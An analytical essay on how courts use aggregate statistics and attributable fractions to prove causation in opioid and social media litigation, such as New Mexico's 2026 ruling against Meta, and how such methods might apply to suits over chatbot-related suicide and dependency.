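Here b is the number of extra deaths associated with one more pill per resident, among counties with similar local conditions such as age and unemployment. The error term covers everything the data leave out.

In an invented example, b is 0.2 deaths per 100,000 people for each pill per resident. A county of 200,000 people receives 60 pills per resident a year, and 20 of these would not have arrived if the companies had behaved properly. Those 20 pills account for 4 deaths per 100,000 people, or 8 deaths a year in the county. If 32 residents die of overdoses each year, the companies' share is a quarter. The regression supplies only b, so the figure of 20 pills has to come from other evidence about what the companies did wrong.

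Scott Hadland and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality From Opioid-Related Overdoses*, studied marketing instead of shipments. They counted the meals, fees and other payments that opioid makers gave doctors in each US county, and compared them with overdose deaths a year later, adjusting for differences between the counties' populations. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of payments per resident was associated with 18% more deaths, a relative risk (RR) of 1.18. This is close to the RR of 1.2 for the invented chatbot and just as hard to interpret, because sales representatives may concentrate on places where doctors already prescribe a lot of opioids. The prescribing could then explain both the payments and the deaths.

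A natural experiment gave stronger evidence. When Purdue Pharma launched the opioid OxyContin in 1996, five states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on special triplicate forms. Purdue expected the forms to discourage prescribing and seems to have marketed the drug less in those states. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert et al., 2022) used this difference to model the overdose death rate in each state and year. The main explanatory variable was whether a state lacked the triplicate rule in the years after the launch. The model also accounted for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected all states in the same year.

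In the years after OxyContin's launch, the triplicate states received less than half as much of it per person as other states. Their overdose death rates had been higher than those of other states before 1996 but were soon lower. Alpert and colleagues estimated that the other states would have had 36% fewer overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 with the triplicate rule. This figure is close to the share of deaths attributable to one company's product, but it combines the effects of the drug's arrival, honest marketing and misleading marketing, and only the misleading marketing is unlawful.

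### When a court will accept a formula

*In re Neurontin* (2013) is the leading American decision in favour of using regression to prove causation. Kaiser, a large health plan, sued Pfizer for fraudulently promoting Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, for conditions it did not help, such as bipolar disorder. Meredith Rosenthal, an economist, compared national figures for promotion and prescriptions, and attributed nearly all of psychiatrists' Neurontin prescriptions for bipolar disorder to the promotion. Pfizer objected that doctors prescribe for many reasons and that Kaiser had to prove what had influenced each of them. The federal appeals court in Boston disagreed and upheld an award of about $142 million. It accepted that a regression can help prove that doctors would not have written the prescriptions without the fraud, though Kaiser also had other evidence.

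Kaiser had paid for all the prescriptions, so it did not matter which ones the fraud had caused. Even if the fraud had caused only a sixth of them, Kaiser could in principle have claimed a sixth of its costs, although no single patient could have won on that figure alone. Other courts have been less receptive. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York again reversed Judge Weinstein and refused to let insurers sue as a class over the antipsychotic Zyprexa, because the doctors' own judgments came between the marketing and the prescriptions.

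Statistics are more controversial when they replace proof of each person's claim. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women alleged sex discrimination in pay and promotion. A lower court had suggested trying a sample of their claims and applying the results to everyone. If 40% of the sampled women had won an average of $5,000, for example, Walmart would have owed the whole class $3 billion. The US Supreme Court rejected this method as "Trial by Formula" because Walmart was entitled to defend its decisions about each woman.

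The pork plant workers in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) were able to rely on a sample because they did similar work and their employer had not recorded the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. An expert made 744 video observations and found that this took an average of about 18 minutes a day in some departments and 21 in another. The workers' experts put the unpaid wages at $6.7 million, but the jury awarded $2.9 million without explaining how it reached that figure. Chief Justice John Roberts worried that nobody could tell which workers the jury thought were owed anything.

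A county that sues for its own costs avoids this problem because it is one plaintiff with one loss, so there are no damages to divide among class members. A class of chatbot users would face the problem because their conversations differ much more than the workers' minutes did. The company could also ask to contest each user's account, as Walmart did.

### Ohio: enough evidence, but no lawful claim

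In the first group of federal opioid cases, known as Track One, manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies asked Polster to rule before trial that two Ohio counties could not prove causation. He refused, and explained why in the *Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants' Summary Judgment Motions on Causation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2019). He had already declined to exclude the counties' main experts, who covered successive parts of the causal chain. Rosenthal concluded that marketing had contributed substantially to the rise in opioid use. Jonathan Gruber, another economist, found that national shipments had risen by more than 500% between 1997 and 2016, and linked the shipments to misuse and deaths. David Cutler estimated the harm in the two counties, and the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes reviewed dozens of other studies.

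The manufacturers objected that the counties had not identified any order the companies should have refused to ship. Polster thought the counties did not have to, because a jury could infer causation from the huge increase in supply together with evidence that the companies' controls had failed completely. The crimes of people who diverted pills did not necessarily break the chain of causation either, since a jury could find that the companies should have foreseen them.

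He also relied on an Ohio rule that once plaintiffs who have suffered a single injury show that each defendant was a substantial factor in it, the defendants must show how to divide the harm. If they cannot, they may each have to pay for all of it. Market-share liability was irrelevant because the counties claimed that all the companies had contributed to the damage, not that one unknown company had caused it.

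Polster's ruling meant only that a reasonable jury could accept the evidence. No jury heard it in Track One, because most of the remaining defendants agreed to pay $260 million just before the trial was due to start in October 2019.

In the Track Three trial, Ohio's Lake and Trumbull Counties argued that Walgreens, CVS and Walmart had filled opioid prescriptions without adequate controls. A jury found the companies liable for a public nuisance in November 2021, and in August 2022 Judge Polster ordered them to pay about $650 million over 15 years to abate it.

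The pharmacies appealed, and the federal appeals court asked Ohio's highest court whether state law allowed the claim. The Ohio Supreme Court's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024) held that it did not. An Ohio law had abolished product liability claims based on earlier court decisions, except those it preserved. The state had then extended the law's definition of such claims to include "any public nuisance claim" about the marketing or sale of a product. The counties argued that the law did not cover suits for abatement, but the court held that the remedy made no difference. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2025) applied this ruling to Track Three, which removed the legal basis for the $650 million award.

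None of this cast doubt on the counties' statistics. If an Ohio county sued OpenAI for public nuisance, the Ohio law would protect the company only if ChatGPT is a product. That could be awkward for OpenAI, which argues in California that ChatGPT is not a product.

### Orange County: which prescriptions were improper?

Four California governments sued Johnson & Johnson, Teva, Endo and Allergan for misleading marketing and lost because their evidence fell short. Judge Peter Wilson, who heard the case without a jury, ruled tentatively for the companies (*California v. Purdue Pharma*, Orange County Superior Court, 2021) and made the decision final the next month.

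The governments proved that prescriptions had risen dramatically between 1997 and 2011, and that misuse and deaths rise with prescriptions. They argued that this was enough, whether or not the extra prescriptions were medically appropriate. Wilson disagreed, because regulators had approved the drugs knowing they were addictive, and California had passed a law to ensure that patients in severe pain could get them. He concluded that the benefits of appropriate prescriptions outweighed the harm, so harm from those prescriptions could not count towards a public nuisance, even if misleading marketing had led to them.

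The governments had offered no estimate of how many prescriptions were inappropriate. This mattered because the same rise in total prescriptions could include very different numbers of inappropriate ones. Suppose doctors go from writing one million prescriptions a year to three million, and 10% of the original million are inappropriate. If the proportion stays at 10%, inappropriate prescriptions rise from 100,000 to 300,000 a year. If it grows to 40%, they rise to 1.2 million. A regression of deaths on total prescriptions would not distinguish between these cases.

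California law required only that each company's contribution be more than "negligible or theoretical", but Wilson said he would have to speculate to find even that. The governments cited *ConAgra*, the lead paint case, in which the court had inferred the effect of advertising from its general pattern. Wilson replied that lead paint had no appropriate indoor use, so the court in that case did not have to separate proper sales from improper ones.

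Wilson was open to aggregate proof. He said the governments could have shown, case by case or in total, how many inappropriate prescriptions doctors wrote and how closely that number followed the marketing. A panel of doctors could have reviewed a random sample of medical records from before and after the campaigns. This would have been expensive, and the doctors would have disagreed about some patients, but even a rough percentage would have been far better than nothing.

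Wilson accepted that people can become addicted while following their doctors' instructions, but his reasoning is harsh toward them. If a company exaggerated a drug's safety and a doctor then prescribed it to a suitable patient, Wilson would count the resulting addiction as a harm that comes with good medicine. But that patient might have chosen something else if they had been told the risk honestly.

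### Oklahoma and West Virginia

Oklahoma won its trial against Johnson & Johnson in 2019. The judge awarded $572 million, then reduced it to $465 million after discovering that he had priced one item at about $107 million instead of $107,000. JURIST's *Oklahoma Supreme Court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson* (2021) reports that the money was for one year of a plan covering 21 government programmes. Clausen Miller's *Pain-killer*, a law firm's commentary, puts the company's share of the state's opioid market at 3%. Under a strict market-share rule, the company would have owed about $14 million.

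The Oklahoma Supreme Court (2021) reversed the award because the state's public nuisance law does not extend to making, marketing and selling prescription opioids. It also objected to holding one company liable for "the acts not of one manufacturer, but an industry". That objection has some force against an award that made a company with 3% of the market pay for a whole year's programme, but much less against a regression that estimates each company's share.

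Huntington and Cabell County sued the three largest drug distributors, lost at trial in 2022 and have since revived their case. The distributors had agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle suits elsewhere. Hard-hit communities in West Virginia stayed out of that national settlement in the hope of getting more (Carrier Management, 2025). The trial judge, David Faber, ruled that selling a lawful medicine could not be a public nuisance, that the distributors had done nothing wrong, and that doctors, pharmacists and drug dealers had broken the chain of causation.

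The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court, asked West Virginia's highest court about the state's nuisance law, but the state court declined to answer. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit decided for itself that the law could cover opioids. It also held that Faber had misunderstood the distributors' duties. He had thought it enough that they did not supply pharmacies that were virtually part of the illegal market, but federal law required them to look for suspicious orders. The court sent the case back for a new decision on wrongdoing and causation, and said that abatement could include more than an order to stop. The ruling revived a $2.5 billion claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025).

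The West Virginia evidence partly supplies what was missing in Orange County. In a given year, the top 1% of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40% of the pills. Two doctors together prescribed more than 24 million pills over roughly two decades, and both lost their licences for overprescribing. The distributors had access to data that would have revealed such doctors. One distributor logged 775 orders above the limit it had set for a single pharmacy, but reported only 16 of them to the DEA as suspicious. These figures make it hard to believe that the number of improper prescriptions was negligible, though they do not give the total.

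### Conversations instead of pills

Hayden Miller, a lawyer writing in Bloomberg Law, expects that cities may sue AI companies over suicide and violence in much the same way. The causal chain would be shorter because no doctor or pharmacist stands between a chatbot and its user. But the opioid plaintiffs could rely on a federal law that required distributors to watch for suspicious orders, and few laws impose a comparable duty on chatbot companies.

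ARCOS shows how many pills reached a county, and death certificates show how many of its residents died of overdoses, so an economist can join the two by county and year. A chatbot provider's logs record exposure in far more detail. They can show what a user wrote, what the chatbot replied, which version of the model was running and how long the conversation lasted. But they rarely show what happened to the user afterwards. If a man writes about suicide and never logs in again, he may have died, or he may have switched to another chatbot.

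A provider could release the number of users in each county, and researchers could compare it with the county's suicide rate. They would probably not detect a small effect this way. A county of 200,000 people has about 28 suicides a year at the national rate. If chatbot use raises a user's risk by a fifth, a county where 40% of people use chatbots would have only about half a suicide a year more than an otherwise identical county where 30% do. The yearly count commonly varies by five through chance alone. Combining data from thousands of counties would reduce the role of chance, but not confounding.

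The problem in Orange County would also recur, because most conversations with chatbots are harmless or useful. A state would fall short, as the California governments did, if it proved only that self-harm had risen along with chatbot use. It would also need to know what share of the conversations was improper. Logs make this share easier to estimate than it was for prescriptions, because reviewers can read a sample of the conversations. But doctors have professional standards for prescribing opioids, and there is no equally settled standard for how a chatbot should talk to a lonely person. A court might use the company's own rules, such as a rule that the chatbot must not encourage self-harm.

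That standard would suit claims about suicide better than claims about dependency. A user might become dependent through hundreds of friendly conversations that broke no rule, just as some patients became addicted to opioids they took as prescribed. A court following Wilson's reasoning might leave that harm out of the total. The state could answer that his reasoning depended on regulators and legislators having already decided that the benefits of opioids were worth the risk, and that no one has made that decision about chatbots as companions.

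## Social media: New Mexico's ruling against Meta and the Los Angeles verdict

In 2026 two American courts held Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, liable for harming young people's mental health. A jury in Los Angeles awarded $6 million to one young woman, who had to prove that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her. A judge in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $567 million to abate a public nuisance across New Mexico, and the state did not have to name any child Meta had made ill. The judge accepted an estimate that about a fifth of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with mental health problems would not have had them without social media. That is close to the one in six in the invented chatbot example, where every injured user who sued alone would lose.

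### What the New Mexico juries counted

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the case into two phases. In the first, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times by misleading people about risks on its platforms. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes Instruction 16, which told jurors to decide how many people under 18 had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if they had been. The count therefore included teenagers who came to no harm on Instagram but would have stayed away if warned, and left out any who developed an eating disorder but would have ignored a warning. The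 75,000 is an estimate of how much Meta's statements increased use, not of how many people were injured.

According to *Meta new mexico jury verdict* (2026), a news report, the jury found 37,500 violations on each of two counts, and the state had wanted a penalty closer to $2 billion. At $5,000 per violation, that penalty would have required 400,000 violations, or 200,000 on each count, which is about the number of teenage Instagram users in the state according to Meta's data. New Mexico seems to have wanted the jury to treat nearly all of them as misled. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can say why they found slightly less than a fifth as many violations.

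In September another New Mexico jury counted violations of the same Act very differently. In a case about what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy, hate speech and misinformation, the jury found 26 statements misleading and multiplied that number by the statements' potential audience in the state (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

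| Case | What the jury counted | Violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Under-18s who used the platform because of missing information | 75,000 | $375 million |
| Privacy | Misleading statements times the people who might have seen them | 43.9 million | $25 billion |

The second count works out to about 1.7 million people per statement, in a state with 2.1 million residents. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the maximum penalty would have been $219.5 billion, but the judge cut it to about $570 per violation. Peter Ormerod, a law professor, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the penalty is most vulnerable on appeal because the state did not prove that any particular person saw the statements. Eric Goldman, another law professor, suspected duplicate counting and asked how often one company can deceive the same person.

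The two juries applied one law to one company in the same year, and their counts differ by a factor of nearly 600.

### From a mental health crisis to Meta

In May 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase, on public nuisance, without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that New Mexico has a youth mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms are "a significant contributing cause".

There was strong evidence that young people's mental health had worsened. The share of high school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013. Major depressive episodes more than doubled over roughly the same period, and the suicide rate among adolescents was 31% higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013. Instagram launched in 2010, so its timing is consistent with causing the decline, but so is the timing of anything else that changed in those years.

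The state also had to show that many teenagers used Meta's platforms. Meta's data showed an average of 180,116 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024. The state has only roughly 140,000 people of those ages, so the figure probably counts accounts, including some duplicates and some with false ages. Most teenagers clearly do use social media, but a careful estimate of harm would need the number of people. Chatbot companies' user figures could have the same flaw.

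Internal documents showed what Meta knew. A 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time on the app. Witnesses described a 2018 report in which employees had called autoplay, endless scrolling and trivial notifications "addictive-like". An August 2022 presentation found that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it when most people are asleep.

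These documents are good evidence that Meta's design choices increased use. Plaintiffs in earlier cases often could not show that a company's conduct had changed how much people bought or used its product. British Columbia had to pass a law that presumed this link for cigarettes, and the Wisconsin families could not show that warnings would have changed what paint people bought. A company that tests its own features can measure how much each one adds to use. But the 18.3% figure has no comparison group. A girl who scrolls at two in the morning may be losing sleep because of Instagram, or she may be on Instagram because she is too anxious to sleep.

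The state also relied on two Surgeon General's advisories. The 2023 advisory warned that features designed to hold users' attention can encourage excessive use, but also said that genes, family, neighbourhood and social conditions shape mental health. An advisory summarises research, so it should not count as evidence separate from the studies it cites.

Clinicians and teachers described what they had seen. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist, said social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children her clinic treated. She could describe how it made them worse in detail that cannot be obtained from a survey. But she sees children who are already ill, and the 30% figure depends on judging how each child would have fared without social media.

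### Relative risks below two

New Mexico's 2023 school survey came closest to measuring an effect. It compared high school students who used social media more than once an hour with those who used it less often. The judgment gives the differences as percentages, which can be converted into relative risks. The last column of the table assumes that social media caused the whole difference.

| Outcome | Relative risk | Attributable fraction among hourly users |
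|---|---|---|
| Attempted suicide | 1.25 | 20% |
| Injury in a suicide attempt | 1.38 | 28% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 1.17 | 15% |
| Persistent sadness or hopelessness | 1.23 | 19% |
| Symptoms of depression | 1.36 | 26% |

All of these relative risks fall well short of the doubling rule, and they are small enough that a modest difference between the two groups of students could explain them.

Zachary Ward, an expert in computational decision science, tried to remove such differences. He analysed the same survey, adjusted for the confounders it had recorded, and reviewed the medical literature, giving priority to studies with strong designs. He concluded that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with at least one concern. He attributed to social media 26% of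 depression symptoms, 20% of anxiety symptoms, 15% of sleep deprivation and 40% of disordered eating among middle school pupils.

If 21% of the children with a concern make up 10% of all children, then nearly half of all children have a concern, so the category must be very broad. That 10% would be about 20,000 children in the state, but their problems would range from too little sleep to a risk of suicide.

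Ward's figures are shares of all cases, including those among children who do not use social media. The population formula can convert them into rough relative risks. If 95% of children use social media, an attributable fraction of 21% corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.28. His highest estimate, 40% for disordered eating, corresponds to 1.7, which is still below 2.

The accuracy of his estimate depends on which confounders the survey measured. A questionnaire may include questions about violence at home but not about a friendship that ended last month. The survey also records use and distress at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

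The state also had testimony from Jean Twenge, a psychologist, that most studies following adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who give it up or cut back in experiments become less lonely and depressed. Those experiments are strong evidence that some of the effect is real. But they usually last a few weeks and often involve adults, so they do little to establish whether the right figure for New Mexico's children is 21%, 10% or 5%.

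### Meta's defence

Three of Meta's experts testified that research had not definitively shown that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid thought their view was too narrow and that the evidence should be considered as a whole. He was right that a civil court does not need definitive proof. He also remarked that none of the three regularly treats patients, but this is a weak objection to an opinion about population statistics, and Ward's own expertise is not clinical.

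Another expert, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis directly. Biedscheid found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and accepted Ward's conclusions as reasonable. Biedscheid did not describe McCrary's criticisms, so a reader of the judgment cannot tell how serious they were.

Meta also relied on a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The report lists other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health, including gun violence, climate change, poverty and isolation. It concludes that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. Biedscheid cites the report for these explanations and for the benefits of social media, but he does not discuss that conclusion. The conclusion does not refute Ward, who had newer data from New Mexico, but it was probably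 Meta's best evidence, and Biedscheid should have addressed it.

Even if Ward is right, his figures cover all social media, and Meta runs only part of it. In 2024, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok, 50% used Instagram and 20% used Facebook. Biedscheid replied that what matters is whether the use is harmful, and he relied on school staff who said Instagram caused more trouble than the other platforms. Their evidence is much more useful for bullying and fights, which staff see, than for depression or lost sleep, because staff can hardly know which app a pupil was using at midnight.

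Ward compared the present with a world that has no social media. In a world without Meta, or with a safer Instagram, teenagers could spend the time on TikTok instead. Biedscheid refused to order strict age checks partly because they would "merely shift users to other, non-party platforms". If users did switch, removing Instagram alone would prevent much less harm than Ward's figures suggest.

### Why a contribution was enough

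Biedscheid could hold Meta liable without knowing how much harm it had caused. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, like California's, counts something as a cause even if it acted together with other causes, as long as it is a significant link to the harm. He also followed *ConAgra*, the California lead paint case, in treating each company's share of the harm as irrelevant to whether that company was a cause.

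The judge answered the argument about other causes with the rule that protects unusually vulnerable plaintiffs. New Mexico's children face more violence and poverty than most, and he held that this did not excuse Meta. But the rule applies only once a plaintiff has shown that the defendant caused the injury, so it cannot be used to decide whether a particular child's depression came from Instagram or from poverty.

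The ruling may survive even if an appeal court rejects Ward's percentages. Biedscheid wrote that, even without them, it was highly probable that Meta's methods of holding attention would increase anxiety, depression and lack of sleep among teenagers. This finding gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Bloomberg Law's *Causation in Social Media Torts Won't Flummox Courts* (2026) similarly argues that courts can handle messier causation than in tobacco cases because they ask whether a foreseeable risk led to the harm. Showing that harm was foreseeable can support a finding of liability but doesn't establish how many people were harmed.

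Meta argued that bullying, sextortion and depression injure individuals but do not interfere with a public right. Its lawyers compared the company to a factory that a court may order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid used that comparison against Meta, holding that the harm spreads from the platforms, as smoke does, to the schools, hospitals and police that have to deal with it. Rhode Island's highest court had rejected this reasoning about lead paint, but the states that have sued OpenAI could use the same argument.

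Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexual conversations with its chatbots. Meta had expressed surprise that teenagers did not use the chatbots as intended, even though it had complained that they evade its safety tools. Biedscheid thought such misuse was to be expected. His reasoning would count against OpenAI's defence that a teenager broke its terms of use. Fortune (2026) reported in August that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was preparing to sue an AI company over a chatbot that he said children had become attached to.

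### From $3.7 billion to $567 million

The state's experts proposed a 15-year programme costing $3.7 billion. About $2.8 billion of this was for treatment, according to KANW (2026), a New Mexico radio station. Meta's economist called it "a spending plan" and said $27 million, less than 1% of the state's figure, would be enough (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Expert Says $27M Is Better Number For Abatement*).

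By June the state had lowered its request to $953 million. *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the state called this sum Meta's "equitable share" of the cost, which makes the share about 26%. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
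| Referral and coordination | $15 million |
| Running and evaluating the programme | $9 million |

The judge cut the state's plan from 15 years to five, because a longer programme would treat harm that does not yet exist. He refused to make Meta pay for new hospitals and clinics. He also reduced the total because other companies had contributed to the harm, although Meta had not offered its own division of liability. In Ohio's opioid cases, a company that failed to show how to divide the harm risked having to pay for all of it.

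Biedscheid says he used Meta's market share for most of the categories, but he doesn't give the percentage or a formula, and the total isn't enough to work them out. A third of $3.7 billion is about $1.23 billion, and the fund is 46% of that. But some of the reduction was for the buildings, and he expected some of the spending to come early in the programme, so the share he used may not be 46%.

Other measures of market share would have given different results. If the daily use figures for YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook are added together, Meta's two platforms account for 70 points out of 200, or 35%. On that basis, Meta would owe about $430 million for the five years, and less if Snapchat were included. The state's own figure of 26% would give about $320 million. If the state planned to spend its $953 million evenly over 15 years, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay more per year than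 the state had requested. The timing of the work may justify the difference, but he does not explain it.

It is also unclear how the fund relates to the number of children Meta harmed. Novak Jones reported that a lawyer for Meta accused the state of making the company pay for the mental health care of every teenager in New Mexico. If the lawyer was right, the calculation should have included an attributable fraction as well as a market share. With Ward's 21%, the $567 million would fall to about $119 million. The state's experts said their plan addressed harms related to social media. If so, applying the 21% would reduce the amount twice for the same reason. Biedscheid agreed with Meta that it should not have to cure harm it did not cause, but he did not show how the fund excludes such harm.

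The judge ordered Meta to hide "like" counts from teenagers by default, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. He did not restrict infinite scrolling, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms, although he found that they encourage compulsive use. His reasons were that restricting them might violate free speech protections or Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and would put Meta at a disadvantage against competitors. PBS noted that it is uncertain how well the measures he ordered will protect children. Meta has said it will appeal.

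### One plaintiff in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles jury gave its verdict in March 2026, a day after the first New Mexico jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps had addicted her and worsened her depression and her distress about her appearance. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

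Meta blamed the plaintiff's troubled home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that she had spent very little time on its feed of short videos. OpenAI makes the same kinds of argument about individual users. Under the substantial factor test, however, a juror who thought her family was the main cause could still find for her if the apps had worsened her condition more than trivially.

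Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw. They therefore had to imagine her looking at similar material on apps without the features that kept her scrolling. That is hard to do, so jurors might understandably have relied on their general impression of the evidence. A plaintiff suing a chatbot company may have an easier task, because the company's own model writes the harmful words.

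The verdict is evidence that these apps injured one person, but unlike New Mexico's statistics, it has no bearing on how many others they injured. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to set the verdict aside. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

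The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had allowed expert testimony that social media can cause harm of this kind. In California, a judge must exclude an opinion that is speculative or lacks a reasonable basis, but should not choose between two reasonable readings of the same research. In federal court, where more than a thousand similar cases are pending, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the opinion probably comes from a reliable method, reliably applied. An expert who estimates an effect from a survey could have difficulty meeting this rule, since the judge may ask why it was enough to adjust for the confounders the survey measured. Biedscheid was deciding the facts himself, so he could hear Ward's evidence before deciding how much weight to give it.

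### Meta's experiment with stopping

The plaintiffs' best internal evidence may be an experiment that Meta began in 2019. Federal court filings made public in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, in which Meta worked with the research firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using its platforms. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project. According to the filings, employees said internally that media coverage of the company had biased the results, though one researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed.

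The objection about media coverage is reasonable. People who stop using an app know they have stopped, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and say they do. But Meta could have tested this, for example by asking people in advance what they expected. Its decision to stop the research is evidence about its conduct, and perhaps about what it feared a better study would find, but it does not make the original result more accurate.

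A much larger experiment, with about 35,000 users, found a small effect in the same direction. Hunt Allcott and other economists, working with Meta, paid some users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election and compared them with users who stopped for only one week. Emotional wellbeing improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who gave up Facebook and 0.04 among those who gave up Instagram.

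Few people would notice such a change in themselves, but it could still matter across a population. Suppose that 10% of people without Facebook are unhappy enough to need treatment, that unhappiness follows a bell curve, and that Facebook shifts everyone by 0.06 standard deviations. The share who need treatment would rise to about 11.1%, an extra 11,000 people in every million, but the relative risk would be only 1.11. The calculation assumes the same effect for everyone and relies on an experiment with adults during an election, so it does not confirm Ward's estimate for children.

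### The settlement with the other states

A federal trial on behalf of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland in August 2026. It ended about a week later, when Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state, subject to a court's approval. *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani) reports that Meta would pay up to $18 billion over ten years to 48 states, all except New Mexico and Florida, with at least $1.5 billion going to California. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) gives a maximum of $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories.

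Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta will pay the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). This condition addresses the problem that stopped Biedscheid from ordering bigger changes, which was that Meta would lose teenagers to competitors with fewer restrictions.

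The $18 billion settlement is a poor measure of the harm Meta did. It comes to less than $60 for each resident of the states that settled, compared with about $270 per resident from New Mexico's abatement fund. The amounts differ mainly because a judge set New Mexico's after a trial, while Meta and the settling states negotiated theirs to avoid the risk of losing. Individuals and school districts did not take part in the settlement, so their suits against Meta continue.

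## What companies' counts of risky conversations show

New Mexico's estimate of the harm done by social media came from a survey of schoolchildren. Chatbot companies can count risky conversations in their own records, and some have published the results. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this is 1.2 million people. The records behind this count are more useful to a court than the count itself, which covers people who seemed to be in danger while using ChatGPT. Many of them might have been in the same danger without it.

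### How a company makes a count

A company's logs contain far more conversations than its staff could read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. To count risky conversations, a company therefore defines a sign of risk, such as suicidal intent, and samples the conversations. A classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically, picks out those that show the sign. Clinicians or other reviewers check some of the labels, and the company applies the resulting share to all its users.

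OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both users and messages. The last column of the table uses Platformer's figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
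| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In the suicide figures, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three groups of people overlap, so adding them up would count some users more than once.

OpenAI's third category, emotional reliance, covers exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is close to what plaintiffs mean by dependency. But a classifier can use only the conversation, so it will miss a user who has stopped seeing his friends and never mentions it.

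A weekly figure is also not enough to calculate a yearly one. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal intent each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week. OpenAI could find the actual total by following accounts over time, and that total matters a good deal for estimating how many people need treatment.

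OpenAI has since updated the number of users but not the rates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, puts weekly users above 900 million. Applying the old 0.15% to the new total gives 1.35 million people, but this assumes the rate has stayed the same, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, describes new safeguards but gives no new estimate of how many users are at risk.

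The result can depend as much on what is counted as on how people use chatbots. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI found that people use ChatGPT as a therapist or friend in about 2% of messages. Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations on its Free and Pro plans as emotional or personal. In a survey for Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. These figures cover different products and populations, but they would probably differ even for one product. A person who asks for emotional support once among a hundred homework questions adds little to the share of messages but counts fully in the survey.

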